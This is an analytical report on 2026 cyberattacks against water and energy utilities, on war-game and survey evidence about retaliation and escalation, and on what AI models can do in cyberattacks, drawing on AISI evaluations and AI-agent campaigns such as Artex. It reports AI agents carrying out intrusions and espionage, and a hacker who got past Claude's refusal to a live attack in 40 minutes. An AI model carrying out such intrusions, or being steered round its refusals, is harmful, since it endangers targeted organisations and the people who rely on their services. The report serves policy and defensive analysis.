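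Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same hackers attacked the British plant and the American utilities. He acknowledged that the devices involved in Britain were unknown, so there is little public evidence for the link beyond the timing and the suspected culprit.

### What the AI-generated scripts changed

On 19 August the National Security Agency, CISA and three other federal bodies issued an advisory about a different set of controllers, made by Siemens. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026; CISA advisory AA26-231a) warns that hackers were using AI to write short programs for breaking into these devices. The hackers disguised the programs as ordinary monitoring tools. Their main targets included energy and water companies, factories and food producers.

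The agencies thought AI had greatly reduced the expertise and time needed to write working attack tools for industrial equipment. Previously, hackers might have had to obtain a controller or study its technical manuals, Mueller told Sabin (*AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, 2026). AI also helped hackers revise their tools quickly.

The AI-generated scripts relied on known flaws and poor security settings. Siemens told Smart Industry that the advisory described no new vulnerabilities in its controllers (*U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*). Installing updates, setting strong passwords and taking the devices off the internet therefore still worked as defenses. The hackers still had to learn what each controller did at a particular site, and the agencies thought this was partly why they were reading data from the devices.

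The advisory does not name a culprit, report any outage caused by the scripts or estimate the time saved. Sabin's article also connects the Siemens devices to the July water attacks, but at the end of July the FBI had seen the activity from those attacks only on Rockwell equipment. The same hackers may have been responsible for both. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber analyst, thought the Siemens activity looked like a continuation of the suspected Iranian campaign. But no public evidence shows that AI played a part in the July attacks, and changing the password on an unprotected controller takes little skill.

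### Why Washington did not formally accuse Iran

By 10 August, American intelligence agencies were confident that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were behind the water attacks. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026), the agencies had not formally said so because they were still debating which group within the Guards was responsible, and perhaps also because they were reluctant to contradict the president. Trump had said he did not think Iran was responsible and had blamed Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz.

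Some news outlets nevertheless reported that federal agencies blamed Iran, though the notices about the July attacks do not identify an attacker. The confusion may come from a warning, first published in April, about Iranian-affiliated hackers attacking controllers at American utilities. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory (AA26-097A)* (2026) shows that the government updated this warning on 22 July, four days before the attacks in Minnesota.

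In CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, Nikita Shah suggests that Trump's denial may have been deliberate, because the attacks were less likely to disrupt fragile negotiations with Tehran if nobody could call them an Iranian escalation. In June, Iranian officials had similarly named no country after the attacks on Iran's banks. But Trump also had a domestic reason to blame a Democratic governor, and his remarks alone cannot show which motive mattered more.

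Lee thought Iran was probably responsible but warned that "probably isn't enough in geopolitics". When everyone expects Iran to attack, another state can imitate its methods and let Iran take the blame.

### Sanctions, and help for the utilities

On 24 August the United States sanctioned nearly 60 people, companies and vessels connected with Iran, including five alleged hackers. Defense One's *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches* (2026) describes the hackers' group as working for Iran's intelligence ministry and stealing data since 2023, whereas American spies suspected the Revolutionary Guards of the water attacks. The accusations against the hackers therefore do not support the view in The National Interest's *Iran's Cyber Retaliation Strategy* (2026) that the sanctions were partly a response to the sabotage of water systems. The week before the sanctions,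 prosecutors charged 17 Iranians, but that case also concerned stolen data and research.

No American strike or cyber operation is publicly known to have been a response to the water attacks. Shah thought secret cyber retaliation highly likely. Outsiders would find it hard to identify, because the two countries were already at war and American forces had other reasons to attack Iranian networks.

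Utilities received mostly advice. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, briefed its roughly 400 members, and CISA published guidance on finding exposed equipment. CISA also had fewer staff to help them. Its funded positions had fallen from more than 4,000 to 2,649 in a year, according to The Cipher Brief.

In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check water systems for cyber weaknesses, but Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, a court halted the rule, and the agency withdrew it. An Arkansas utility was among the victims in July 2026. The largest association of water utilities, which also opposed the 2023 rule in court, now supports a bill to create minimum cybersecurity requirements.

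The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Indiana, Maryland and New York already require security assessments and had no known victims. That is weak evidence that the laws worked. If the hackers had hit 12 of the 50 states at random, they would have missed all three about 43 percent of the time. The evidence for disconnecting equipment is better. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, keeps its water system off the internet, which largely protected it from this kind of attack.

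Britain's known response was also defensive. Ministers briefed the heads of energy companies on how to protect their plants, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*. The government was already updating its cyber security rules, and it announced no retaliation. If Iran attacked the plant to change British policy, it failed, because Britain extended permission for American forces to fly what it called defensive missions against Iran from British bases. The Revolutionary Guards had said in July that any base used against Iran was a legitimate target.

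### Retaliation, preparation or pressure

The war makes retaliation an obvious motive. Shah reports that CyberAv3ngers, a group believed to be linked to the Revolutionary Guards, claimed the water attacks as revenge for attacks on Iranian infrastructure and the city of Minab. But the July attacks do not seem to have been a response to a single event. Iran-linked hackers had been disrupting American water and energy sites since soon after the war began in February, and Shah traces some of the access they used to January 2025. The hackers may simply have used access they already had. Orders from Tehran that followed a specific American strike would be much stronger evidence of retaliation.

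In the same statement, CyberAv3ngers called the attacks a warning to the United States to back down, so the group may have wanted both revenge and pressure. But the attacks were poorly designed for applying pressure. McLaughlin reported on 12 August that no group had claimed them more than two weeks after they began, and "back down" is too vague for a government to know what would satisfy the attacker. A prompt claim with a specific demand, or a pause in the attacks when talks advanced, would be better evidence that the attacks were meant as pressure. Shah also doubts that Iran's leaders ordered the attacks. The war had damaged their communications, and middle-ranking officers may have acted on their own or tried to sabotage the negotiations.

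BESA Center's *Iranian Cyber Sabotage Is Targeting US Water Systems* treats the campaign as physical sabotage and stresses that a compromised controller could cause a chemical overdose. The disabled alarms are the best evidence for this view. However, the effects reported to the FBI were flooding and lost pressure, and in most towns the hackers did much less. They may have been holding back or may not have known how to do more. Investigators could learn which by checking whether the hackers had working control of dangerous equipment but didn't use it.

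The July attacks make little sense as preparation for a later attack. Hackers who want to keep hidden access do not lock out operators, because that reveals the intrusion and prompts utilities across the country to disconnect their equipment. The activity against Siemens controllers looks much more like preparation, since the hackers disguised their tools and studied the devices, and the agencies that discovered it thought so too. If the same group was responsible for both, it was using up its easy access to water systems while looking for better access elsewhere.

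On the available evidence, the water attacks were most likely opportunistic harassment by people on Iran's side of the war who wanted revenge and hoped to frighten Americans. Too little is known about the attack on the British power plant to draw the same conclusion.

*U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers* (Geller, 2026) reported on 7 December that CyberAv3ngers had begun a new campaign against the energy sector. Palo Alto Networks, the security company that described the campaign, thought the group was becoming bolder and more destructive. If investigators find that the group is using access or tools developed during the summer, that will considerably strengthen the case that it was preparing for more serious attacks.

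## What war games and surveys show about escalation

Most known cyberattacks on power, water and banking have been too mild to show how a government would respond to a severe one. Researchers have tried to study this with war games, in which people play officials or executives in an invented crisis, and with survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of the same story. Most participants avoid force, but the evidence for this is much stronger for attacks that kill nobody than for attacks that would cripple a country.

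### Two days of attacks at the Naval War College

In July 2017 about 125 people from companies, government and research institutions met at the US Naval War College to respond to cyberattacks on an imaginary country modelled on the United States. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer planned 33 attacks for each of two days, across 14 sectors, and dropped a few when players' actions made them implausible (*Navy-Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game 2017*, 2017). The effects ranged from lost data to physical damage, deaths and a nuclear accident. The attacker was a hostile state under an oil embargo on the first day and an extremist group on the second. Players knew from the start who was attacking them.

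The companies and local officials mostly handled the attacks themselves. Two-thirds of their actions were internal measures or public statements, and only 1 percent were requests for retaliation. *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure*, a War on the Rocks essay by the game's director, Jacquelyn Schneider, reports three such requests to the Defense Department, all after major attacks on the electricity and nuclear sectors.

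This is weak evidence of how a country would respond, because power companies do not decide whether to launch airstrikes. The players representing the Defense Department and Cyber Command proposed both conventional and cyber retaliation with little prompting from the companies. The federal team also used military force more against the hostile state than against the extremists. The team had little to fear from the imaginary state, which had no nuclear weapons and could not reach the players' country with conventional ones.

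In discussion, players agreed that any death would make a cyberattack a national security incident, but nobody could name a sum of money that would. Yet they responded to fatal attacks in much the same way as to non-fatal ones, and only the two attacks with nuclear effects led to clearly different behaviour. Players also cared about how far a disruption spread. Attacks on energy killed no more people than attacks on chemical plants, but players more often chose energy as a sector that had suffered a national security incident, because losing power affected every other sector.

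The attacks also closed the banks and the stock market on both days. Schneider and colleagues write that only 7 to 8 percent of respondents considered the attacks on finance a national security incident. This figure probably understates the players' concern, because the accompanying chart seems to show each sector's share of all the choices players made, and the average share across 14 sectors would be about 7 percent. Another question provides better evidence. Fewer than 5 percent chose the effect on the stock market as the main reason an attack became a national security incident.

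### Deaths, money and the weapon used

Sarah Kreps and Schneider tested whether public support for retaliation depends on the weapon used as well as the damage done. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online labour market and had each read about a cyberattack, airstrikes or a nuclear attack on American infrastructure, with varying severity. They wrote in Good Authority that when a cyberattack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of respondents supported airstrikes in return, compared with 55 percent after a conventional attack and 62 percent after a nuclear one.

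Some scholars therefore describe the line between hacking and bombing as a firebreak, which a conflict does not easily cross. Kreps and Schneider suggest that it may exist because respondents cannot imagine a cyberattack on the scale of 9/11, because the culprit is harder to identify, and because deaths from a failed grid would come days later. If lack of imagination is the main reason, the firebreak could disappear after the first catastrophic cyberattack. It is also fairly narrow, since 42 percent of respondents still supported bombing another country.

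Other surveys confirm that deaths strongly affect public support for retaliation. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed 2,028 people television news reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks on infrastructure in the United States, Britain and Israel. They found that only lethal cyberattacks prompted strong calls for military strikes, and that the reports led to those calls by making people angry. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das likewise found that casualties raised support for airstrikes much more than economic damage did.

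Money may matter more to the public than it did to the War College players. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans favour retaliation in kind. According to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), the survey's respondents thought that billions of dollars of damage deserved the same retaliation as several deaths. The type of target and the attacker's reasons mattered less. The survey and War College results are compatible, because choosing a punishment from a list is easier than naming the financial loss at which the armed forces should become involved. An attack on a clearing system could therefore create strong pressure to retaliate even if it killed no one.

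That pressure may be easy to relieve. Shandler's *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* argues from a survey experiment that even a minor cyberattack with little practical effect can satisfy voters who expect a show of strength. Many voters may not notice the original attack. In a poll about SolarWinds, a large spying operation discovered in 2020, only 48 percent of Americans said they had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about it, according to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*. Survey experiments make everyone read about the attack, so they may overstate the demand for retaliation after a quiet intrusion, though a long blackout would be hard to miss.

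### Cyber operations as a way out of a crisis

Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano go further and argue that cyber operations can calm a crisis. A leader who feels obliged to respond to a rival can order a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. The attack shows some willingness to act, but it usually kills nobody, and either side can pretend it did not happen. They call this an off-ramp. They expect states to combine cyber operations with diplomatic, economic or military measures, because a cyber operation is a weak and ambiguous signal that achieves little by itself.

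*De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* (2022) describes the researchers' main test. They gave 400 people, including 213 students, 100 members of the military and 40 government officials, briefing papers about a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. The papers varied in whether the rival seemed to be using cyber operations and whether the participant could use them in response. Participants gave their first reaction and then chose three measures from a menu. The researchers added up the severity of those measures to see who had chosen a harsher response than average. Each row of the table covers 100 people.

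| Situation | First reaction: de-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate | Unsure | Chose a harsher response than average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival uses cyber, cyber options available | 41 | 51 | 5 | 3 | 29 |
| Rival uses cyber, no cyber options | 44 | 46 | 3 | 7 | 48 |
| Rival does not use cyber, cyber options available | 57 | 35 | 7 | 1 | 30 |
| Rival does not use cyber, no cyber options | 28 | 67 | 5 | 0 | 41 |

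Only 20 of the 400 people initially wanted to escalate, and having cyber options made no clear difference to that number. Cyber options made people twice as likely to favour de-escalation, but only when the rival had not used cyber operations itself. When it had, 41 people with cyber options wanted to de-escalate, against 44 without them. A country whose grid has just been hacked is in that second situation, so these first reactions offer it little reassurance. The responses people eventually chose fit the theory better. People with cyber options chose harsh responses less often in both situations, although Jensen and Valeriano consider these choices a less reliable measure than the first reactions.

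The cyber options that people preferred were also mild. They often chose to disrupt the rival's networks with older hacking tools as a warning, or to compromise individual soldiers' personal data instead of making a public show of force. Both are much milder than a blackout, so the experiment does not show that attacking a grid would reduce tensions. It also recorded only one side's choices, and a mild operation can ease a crisis only if the rival agrees that it was mild.

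Jensen and Valeriano put a similar crisis to 1,000 adults in each of three countries for the Atlantic Council. About 10 percent of Americans, 16 percent of Russians and 6 percent of Israelis wanted to escalate. Cyber options encouraged Russians to de-escalate but made little difference to the overall preferences of Americans and Israelis. The options also affected which measures people chose. Among Americans, 110 without cyber options chose a show of military force, compared with 66 with them. Israelis with cyber options chose limited military strikes more often than expected, although only nine people did.

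In other games, players treated cyber operations as dangerous. Jensen and David Banks ran a simulated dispute in the South China Sea with military officers and students. The players often tried to calm the crisis and rarely used offensive cyber operations. In a follow-up survey of 800 people, which Jensen and Banks reported in The Monkey Cage, 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent preferred minor diplomatic or economic steps, and 18 percent chose offensive cyber operations. Schneider reviewed War College games from 2011 to 2016 and found that players used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes, partly because they feared nuclear escalation.

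These results support the idea that officials hold back from cyberattacks, but undermine the idea that cyberattacks give states a way out of a crisis without military force. If officials avoid hacking because they think it might lead to nuclear war, they are unlikely to see a rival's cyberattack as a mild alternative to bombing.

In a later war game, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*) divided 580 players into 115 teams and gave some of them a way to hack a rival's nuclear command systems, a weakness in their own, or both. Teams that could hack the rival behaved most riskily, because they became overconfident and this encouraged them to plan attacks on its nuclear forces. Fear of their own weakness did not push teams into using nuclear weapons first. Hidden access to a power grid could plausibly create the same false confidence, though the game did not test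 that.

### Why hacking is a poor tool for escalation

Borghard and Lonergan argue that cyberattacks do too little harm to provoke a military response. They also attribute restraint to the way cyber operations work, regardless of what players or voters think. A victim that wants to hack back may not have a cyber weapon ready, and any it has may not work for long. General Paul Nakasone, then the head of Cyber Command, said in 2019 that his command's capabilities "rarely last 6 months", whereas a guided bomb can remain useful for 5 to 15 years. Each exchange of attacks also leads defenders to close more weaknesses, so both sides have to stop and find new ones, which gives leaders time to calm down.

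Even when a cyberattack is ready, its effect is uncertain and often small. Using it may reveal the tool and end any spying that the same access made possible. A state may therefore prefer to save the attack for a more important dispute.

Cyber operations are also a poor way to send clear signals. According to War on the Rocks, revealing an intrusion can ruin the operation, but keeping it secret means the victim has to guess its purpose.

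One objection is that states can prepare access in peacetime, as China appears to have done in American utilities. Borghard and Lonergan accept this but reply that the access would be hard to maintain once both sides were defending their networks, so an attacker could not keep escalating. Their reply is more reassuring about a long series of cyberattacks than about the first one, which could be enough to make a victim consider military force.

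They also accept that rivals may disagree about how serious an attack is. They recommend better communication, such as under a 2013 agreement that lets the United States and Russia discuss cyber incidents through centres set up to reduce nuclear risk. This could help governments that want to explain their actions, but an attacker that denies involvement would not use it for that purpose.

### What real incidents add

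Real incidents fit this account fairly well, since the known military responses to hacking have targeted armed groups, not rival states. In 2012 an attack attributed to Iran wiped more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and no military crisis followed. Valeriano and Jensen studied real incidents for the Cato Institute, a think tank, and concluded that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them", the Washington Post reported. States also seem to hold back even when they know who attacked them. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research on Gulf states that looked for face-saving ways to avoid escalation when they were confident who had hacked them.

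But there have been few serious attacks, and a real danger can be missed in a short record. If rivals at peace had carried out ten serious attacks, each with an independent 10 percent chance of provoking a military response, there would still be a 35 percent chance that none of them did. Most governments planning an eleventh attack would consider a 10 percent risk very high.

The record may also look safe because attackers chose their targets carefully. A government that expects a rival to bomb it for blacking out the capital will probably pick a smaller target or leave the grid alone. The attacks that happen are therefore mostly ones the attacker expected the victim to tolerate. Victims' restraint after those attacks is poor evidence of what would follow a deliberate attempt to leave millions of people without power for weeks.

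### How much the experiments can prove

The main objection to the off-ramp theory is that it lacks evidence from the most dangerous kind of crisis, a military one between two nuclear-armed peers. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, published during the Biden administration, observed that nobody had experience of cyber operations in such a crisis and advised policymakers to temper or abandon hopes that cyber operations would calm one. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, has also called for more rigour in judging what cyber operations achieve.

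Players also risk nothing. They may be bolder than real leaders because nobody will die, or calmer because they face no angry voters or frightened advisers, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Many participants were students or paid survey-takers, and most were American. The higher share of Russians who wanted to escalate in the Atlantic Council survey suggests that nationality matters, but ordinary Russians' answers are weak evidence of how the Kremlin would act.

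Schneider and colleagues defend war games as a way to study decisions that are rare and mostly secret. Their games last for hours, and players have to argue with a team and explain their plans, as real advisers do. The researchers cite the strategist Thomas Schelling, who recalled games so absorbing that players began to treat the crisis as one that could be real. Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* justifies surveys of ordinary citizens separately, because public opinion can encourage a government to fight or hold it back. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Schneider adds that without such data people fall back on analogies with Pearl Harbor or 9/11, which direct attention to the worst cases or to unlikely ones.

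These are good reasons to use games for comparisons, such as whether teams behave differently when they can hack a rival, but much weaker reasons to treat a result as a forecast. If 5 percent of players escalate, it doesn't follow that a real government has a 5 percent chance of doing so. Agreement between different methods does make the findings somewhat more credible. Officers, students and ordinary citizens mostly chose to avoid force, and real governments have behaved similarly after attacks that killed nobody. For attacks that kill many people, the surveys find substantial support for airstrikes, but there are no real cases to check them against.

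### Recent games with AI or attacks on finance

Several exercises since 2025 have included AI, but they were not designed to measure whether it makes escalation more likely. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest, a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. About a week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. This is a useful test of decisions under uncertainty, since advisers who had already blamed a rival state would have been wrong. However, RAND used the same scenario in all four runs, so the exercise could not isolate the effect of AI. To do that, researchers would have to give similar groups the same attack and tell only some of them that AI agents had carried it out.

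RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants had no agreed triggers for deciding when an AI incident became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. National agencies also did not know how exposed their critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks. Such delays could prevent hasty retaliation, but they would also leave less time to limit the damage.

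Other researchers have used AI to play the enemy. In CSIS's 2026 exercise *Red Kraken*, a trained AI agent played Beijing in a cyber campaign, and CSIS considered it effective at imitating Chinese behaviour. That is hard to verify, because nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what Beijing would do in such a crisis. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a similar trial from November 2025, in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI opponent in a fictional Arctic crisis. The trial tested whether AI could credibly imitate a state, a question that has to be settled before such games can provide good evidence about escalation.

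The largest recent financial exercise was Quantum Dawn VIII, which SIFMA, an American securities industry association, held from 4 to 6 November 2025. About 1,000 people from more than 100 financial institutions, public agencies and other organisations took part. Protiviti's *SIFMA’s Quantum Dawn VIII After-Action Report* describes a scenario that combined a category 5 hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage at a company that markets depend on, and a cyberattack that used a previously unknown flaw and that investigators blamed on a state. SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* recommends that firms practise disconnecting from one another and reconnecting, which took some Ghanaian banks days in 2026. The exercise tested response and recovery, so it is better evidence of how banks would cope with a state's attack than of how a government would respond to one.

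## What AI systems can do in cyberattacks

AI models can now break into a fairly secure test network without human help, and spies and criminals used AI agents against hundreds of organisations in autumn 2026. No country is known to have suffered a massive cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents like the one in RAND's exercise. To cut power or stop payments, an attacker has to find a flaw, use it to get in, move through the network to the critical systems and then cause the physical or financial effect. There is good evidence that AI can do the first three steps, but the evidence for the last is much weaker and comes mostly from laboratories.

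### Finding flaws

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit software flaws without human guidance. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In Anthropic's testing, it turned flaws into working attacks 72.4 percent of the time.

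Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, but through Project Glasswing it let selected technology companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* notes that some of the flaws were decades old, and that there were fears the model would eventually reach criminals.

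Many attacks on infrastructure don't require a previously unknown flaw. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) makes this point about the suspected Iranian attacks on American controllers. An AI model that finds unknown flaws adds little to an attack on a town water utility that leaves its equipment exposed, but it could help much more against a large power company or clearing house that has already fixed its obvious weaknesses.

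### Getting in and moving through a network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos Preview two kinds of exercise. In the simpler kind, a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level exercises of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

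In the other kind of test, the model has to attack a simulated network from beginning to end. AISI's network The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, and was the first model to complete all 32.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results for Zero Energy, its hardest network so far. It represents the office network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research and, despite its name, has nothing to do with electricity. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

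The table shows how often each model completed the whole attack. The May figures are for a newer version of Mythos Preview. They come from gentic.news, and Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* gives their date.

| Simulated network | What it represents | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
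| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company | Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Better-defended research company | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Better-defended research company | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Better-defended research company | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

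Each model made only ten attempts, so the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is too large to be luck. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and that its median cost was $168. AISI had spent five months building the network. AISI also saw the models form and test their own hypotheses and write their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier simulations.

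A real company would be harder to attack in some ways than the simulated network. Nobody was watching that network for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI therefore draws no conclusion about whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do harm in a live network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies, particularly those that neglect basic security. It expects the companies could detect such attacks, but they would also have to respond in time.

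AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions of these models refuse such work. But safeguards may only delay a determined attacker. CSIS describes a hacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies with help from Claude and ChatGPT, and who went from Claude's first refusal to a live attack in just 40 minutes. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control because users can remove the safeguards. AISI's work suggests that these models trail the best ones by four to six months, so the NCSC expects them to reach similar hacking ability during 2027.

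### Tests on industrial equipment

In April, Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower simulation because it got stuck in the ordinary office part, so the failure was not a measure of what it could do with industrial controls. A month later, the newer version completed the attack in some of its attempts.

The consulting firm Booz Allen let AI agents operate physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when something blocked them. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Sandworm needed about five months to reach the Ukrainian control systems it attacked in 2015. The agents had an easier task, since Sandworm had to find its own way into real companies,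 but even a much slower agent would save an attacker a great deal of time.

Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, and it ran its test in a laboratory rather than a working power station with operators on duty. But other tests suggest the same thing. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report in which Claude helped develop strategies for attacking the kind of controller that water utilities use.

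In the largest known test of this kind, the security company Frenos measured how well ten AI models could plan attacks. It gave them information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a particular objective. The models made 2,520 attempts to write a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent of attempts. The best open-weight model from outside the United States succeeded in 36.2 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the best American open-weight model.

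If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252, so these differences are probably real. They are hard to interpret because Frenos did not name the models. A low score might mean that a model could not plan an attack, or that it could but refused. Frenos also sells security products to owners of industrial systems, so alarming results are good for its business. But its researchers used fairly simple software to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better software could have raised the scores.

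A step that looks sound in a plan can still fail in a real attack because the equipment is older than the plan assumes or because an operator notices something odd. The models also began with information that a real attacker would have to collect. Some attackers may already have it. Dragos found that Volt Typhoon had stolen maps of American energy systems.

### From one AI agent to mass intrusions

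In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which an AI agent, its own model Claude, carried out most of the steps, from scouting the targets to extracting their data. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Claude sometimes made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

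After the announcement of Mythos Preview, CSIS still called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and thought that AI mainly made existing methods faster and cheaper. Its view of autonomous attacks has held up less well than its view of speed and cost, because by October 2026 Chinese hackers were running AI agents against hundreds of organisations at once.

They used Artex, a Chinese program that coordinates several AI agents to probe a network for weaknesses. Companies run such tests on their own networks, but anyone can point the program at someone else's. Its author withdrew it on 8 October. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that modified copies and a paid edition remained in use, and that one copy contained a backdoor.

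Nine days after the withdrawal, a state-backed Chinese group known as Vapor Panda began a campaign with Artex. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and 19 organisations in the United States, some of them in the nuclear and financial sectors. Kapko's source, the security company CrowdStrike, had previously seen hackers type up to 40 commands an hour, but with Artex the rate could exceed 1,500.

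It is less clear how many of these organisations the hackers got into. CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70 percent of the targets, roughly 140, were confirmed victims or showed evidence that gave it moderate confidence of a break-in. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine. The true number of break-ins probably lies between the two, because some of the 140 may have kept the hackers out, and investigators rarely see everything that happens inside a victim's network.

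Trent (2026) explains in *ARTEX at Scale* that a human operator directed a hierarchy of agents, which shared information and tried another route when one failed. The operator mostly gave instructions, and the agents carried them out. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) identifies one of the two underlying models as DeepSeek, whose Chinese developer publishes open-weight models. The group therefore did not depend on Anthropic or OpenAI, either of which could have closed its accounts.

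Arghire (2026) reports in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* that a second Chinese group, Storm-0940, also used Artex against hundreds of organisations that autumn and gained high-level access at some of them. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with a day of the month left. Part of the increase could be because investigators had learned what to look for.

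CrowdStrike classifies the Vapor Panda campaign as espionage, and nobody is publicly known to have lost power or access to payments because of it. The clearest signs of AI in sabotage are still modest, such as the probably AI-written wiper in Poland and the AI-generated scripts for Siemens controllers that American agencies reported in August. Officials in Ghana have not published evidence for the governor's claim of an "agent swarm".

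### The Korean banks

A few weeks before Vapor Panda's campaign, an attacker used Artex against South Korean banks. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) lists at least five affected lenders. Shinhan Bank reported that the attack exposed the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. KB Kookmin and Hana reported about 200 affected customers between them.

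CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. One clue was that someone had asked an AI tool to write a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province. The same person had first entered a birth date that would make them 19, so the details may be false. Police had not established whether the attacker was one person or an organised group. If it was one person, then a single hacker with cheap AI can now attack a large part of a country's banking sector in about a week.

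The hackers seem to have used ordinary methods. Pape (2026), in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, attributes the break-ins to basic security lapses that American regulators also keep criticising. The known harm was limited to stolen data. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* likewise describes a campaign that extracted information, which is very different from stopping transfers between banks.

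South Korea requires banks to keep their internal networks separate from outside ones, but regulators are considering relaxing the rules so that banks can use external AI services to find weaknesses. That could help banks repair flaws sooner, but separation helps stop an intruder from getting from a public website to the systems that move money.

### What defenders gain

AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers use them. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws. *Energy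 Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that American officials are using AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another.

A fix protects only those who install it, and publishing one can alert attackers to the flaw. The NCSC now advises organisations to update internet-facing systems within hours. Organisations can often update office computers that quickly, but utilities find it much harder, because testing or upgrading industrial equipment can interrupt service. For a while, AI may therefore improve security faster at software companies than at power stations.

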